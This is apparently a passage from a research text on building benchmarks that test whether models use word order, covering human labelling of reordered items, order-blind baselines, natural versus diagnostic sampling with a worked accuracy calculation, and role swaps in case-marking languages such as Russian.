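People should label the reordered items without assuming that the answer has changed, because some reorderings keep the meaning and others are ambiguous. For example, all ten people who judged the Winoground caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" accepted it for both photographs. Designers should therefore get several independent judgements of each item and drop items on which people disagree. An entailment model is a poor substitute for human judges because it may also handle word order poorly.

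Balancing the labels for each sentence doesn't remove cues that come from comparing two sentences, such as the swap distance that Yu and Ettinger found in PAWS. Designers can control for swap distance by including equal numbers of both labels at each distance. They can then train a classifier on only sentence length, swap distance and fluency, and check that it does no better than guessing. They should also reorder the original words rather than generate a new sentence, because a generator may also change the wording, as happened in the ALEE test of Michail and colleagues.

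A test also needs rewordings and reorderings that keep the meaning. Otherwise, a model could pass by treating every change as a change of meaning. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) favours SugarCrepe++, an extension of SugarCrepe, for a similar reason. SugarCrepe++ includes a second correct caption in different words, so a model can no longer identify the wrong caption by a difference in wording.

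Researchers should report an order-blind baseline beside every score. On perfectly matched items it must score exactly 50%, and any other result means the words differ somewhere. On unmatched items, the baseline should be as strong as possible. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the usual baseline, an average of word vectors, loses information about the words as well as their order. Beating it therefore doesn't prove a model combines words correctly.

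Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model handles word order in general. Gardner and colleagues note that test sets like these can reveal failures but can't confirm that a model has the intended ability, because no set covers every case. Test items should at least use sentence patterns that are absent from any special training data.

### Natural or diagnostic sampling?

A benchmark could include order-critical items as often as they occur in real text, or much more often. The argument for matching real text is that the score then estimates how often a model will be right in use. A test full of role swaps could understate how well a model would do at a job where they are rare, such as sorting news by topic.

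Gardner and colleagues argue for diagnostic items. Ordinary training and test sets come from the same source, so they tend to have the same gaps, and a simple rule that works on one also works on the other. Natural sampling is also inefficient for studying rare cases. In QQP, about one pair in 2,000 has the same words in both questions but different meanings. Finding 400 such pairs by natural sampling would require about 800,000 question pairs, twice as many as QQP contains.

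Separate scores can serve both aims. If r is the share of order-critical items in some use, the expected accuracy there is

(1 − r) × accuracy on other items + r × accuracy on order-critical items.

Suppose one model gets 50% of order-critical items right and another gets 95%, while both get 92% of the other items right. If order-critical items make up 5% of the test, the models' overall accuracies are 89.9% and 92.2%, a difference that is easy to overlook. If they make up 30%, the accuracies are 79.4% and 92.9%. A single average over a mixed test would hide the 45-point gap on order-critical items, and it would depend on how many of those items the designers included.

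The calculation needs a realistic estimate of an order-blind model's accuracy on order-critical items. Such a model can score only 50% on matched pairs, but it may do better on natural text, because writers usually use the more plausible order. To measure this, researchers could have people mark the order-critical items in a natural sample, then score the model on the whole sample, on those items alone and on the matched pairs.

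### Languages that mark roles by case

Translating an English role-swap test into another language doesn't always produce a test of word order. In Russian, "sobaka ukusila cheloveka" and "cheloveka ukusila sobaka" both mean that the dog bit the man. The endings show who did what, and the order mainly changes the emphasis. To say that the man bit the dog, a speaker changes the word endings to get "chelovek ukusil sobaku". A bag-of-words model that treats each form as a separate word can detect that change, so the 50% ceiling no longer applies.

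Russian role swaps need nouns whose form is the same for subject and object. "Mat' lyubit doch'" normally means that the mother loves the daughter, and "doch' lyubit mat'" that the daughter loves the mother. Other kinds of item are easier to write, such as those that move a negation. "Ya ne mog priyti" means "I couldn't come", while the same four words in the order "ya mog ne priyti" mean "I could have not come".

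Tests in such languages should also include reorderings that leave the roles unchanged. A model that has learned from English to take the first noun as the subject would get "cheloveka ukusila sobaka" wrong. English role swaps wouldn't reveal this error, because the first noun in those sentences is usually the subject.

The importance of word endings varies widely between languages. Feldman and colleagues replaced every word in their test sentences with its dictionary form. This changed 55.5% of the words in Russian, 34.4% in German, 19.1% in English and 0.7% in Chinese. The models were then much worse at predicting a hidden word in Russian, German and Spanish, but hardly any worse in Chinese. The replacement removes tense and number as well as case, so these declines don't measure the value of case alone.

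For a language like Russian, researchers could report two order-blind baselines, one given full word forms and the other given only dictionary forms. The difference between their scores on role swaps would show how much the word endings reveal without word order.
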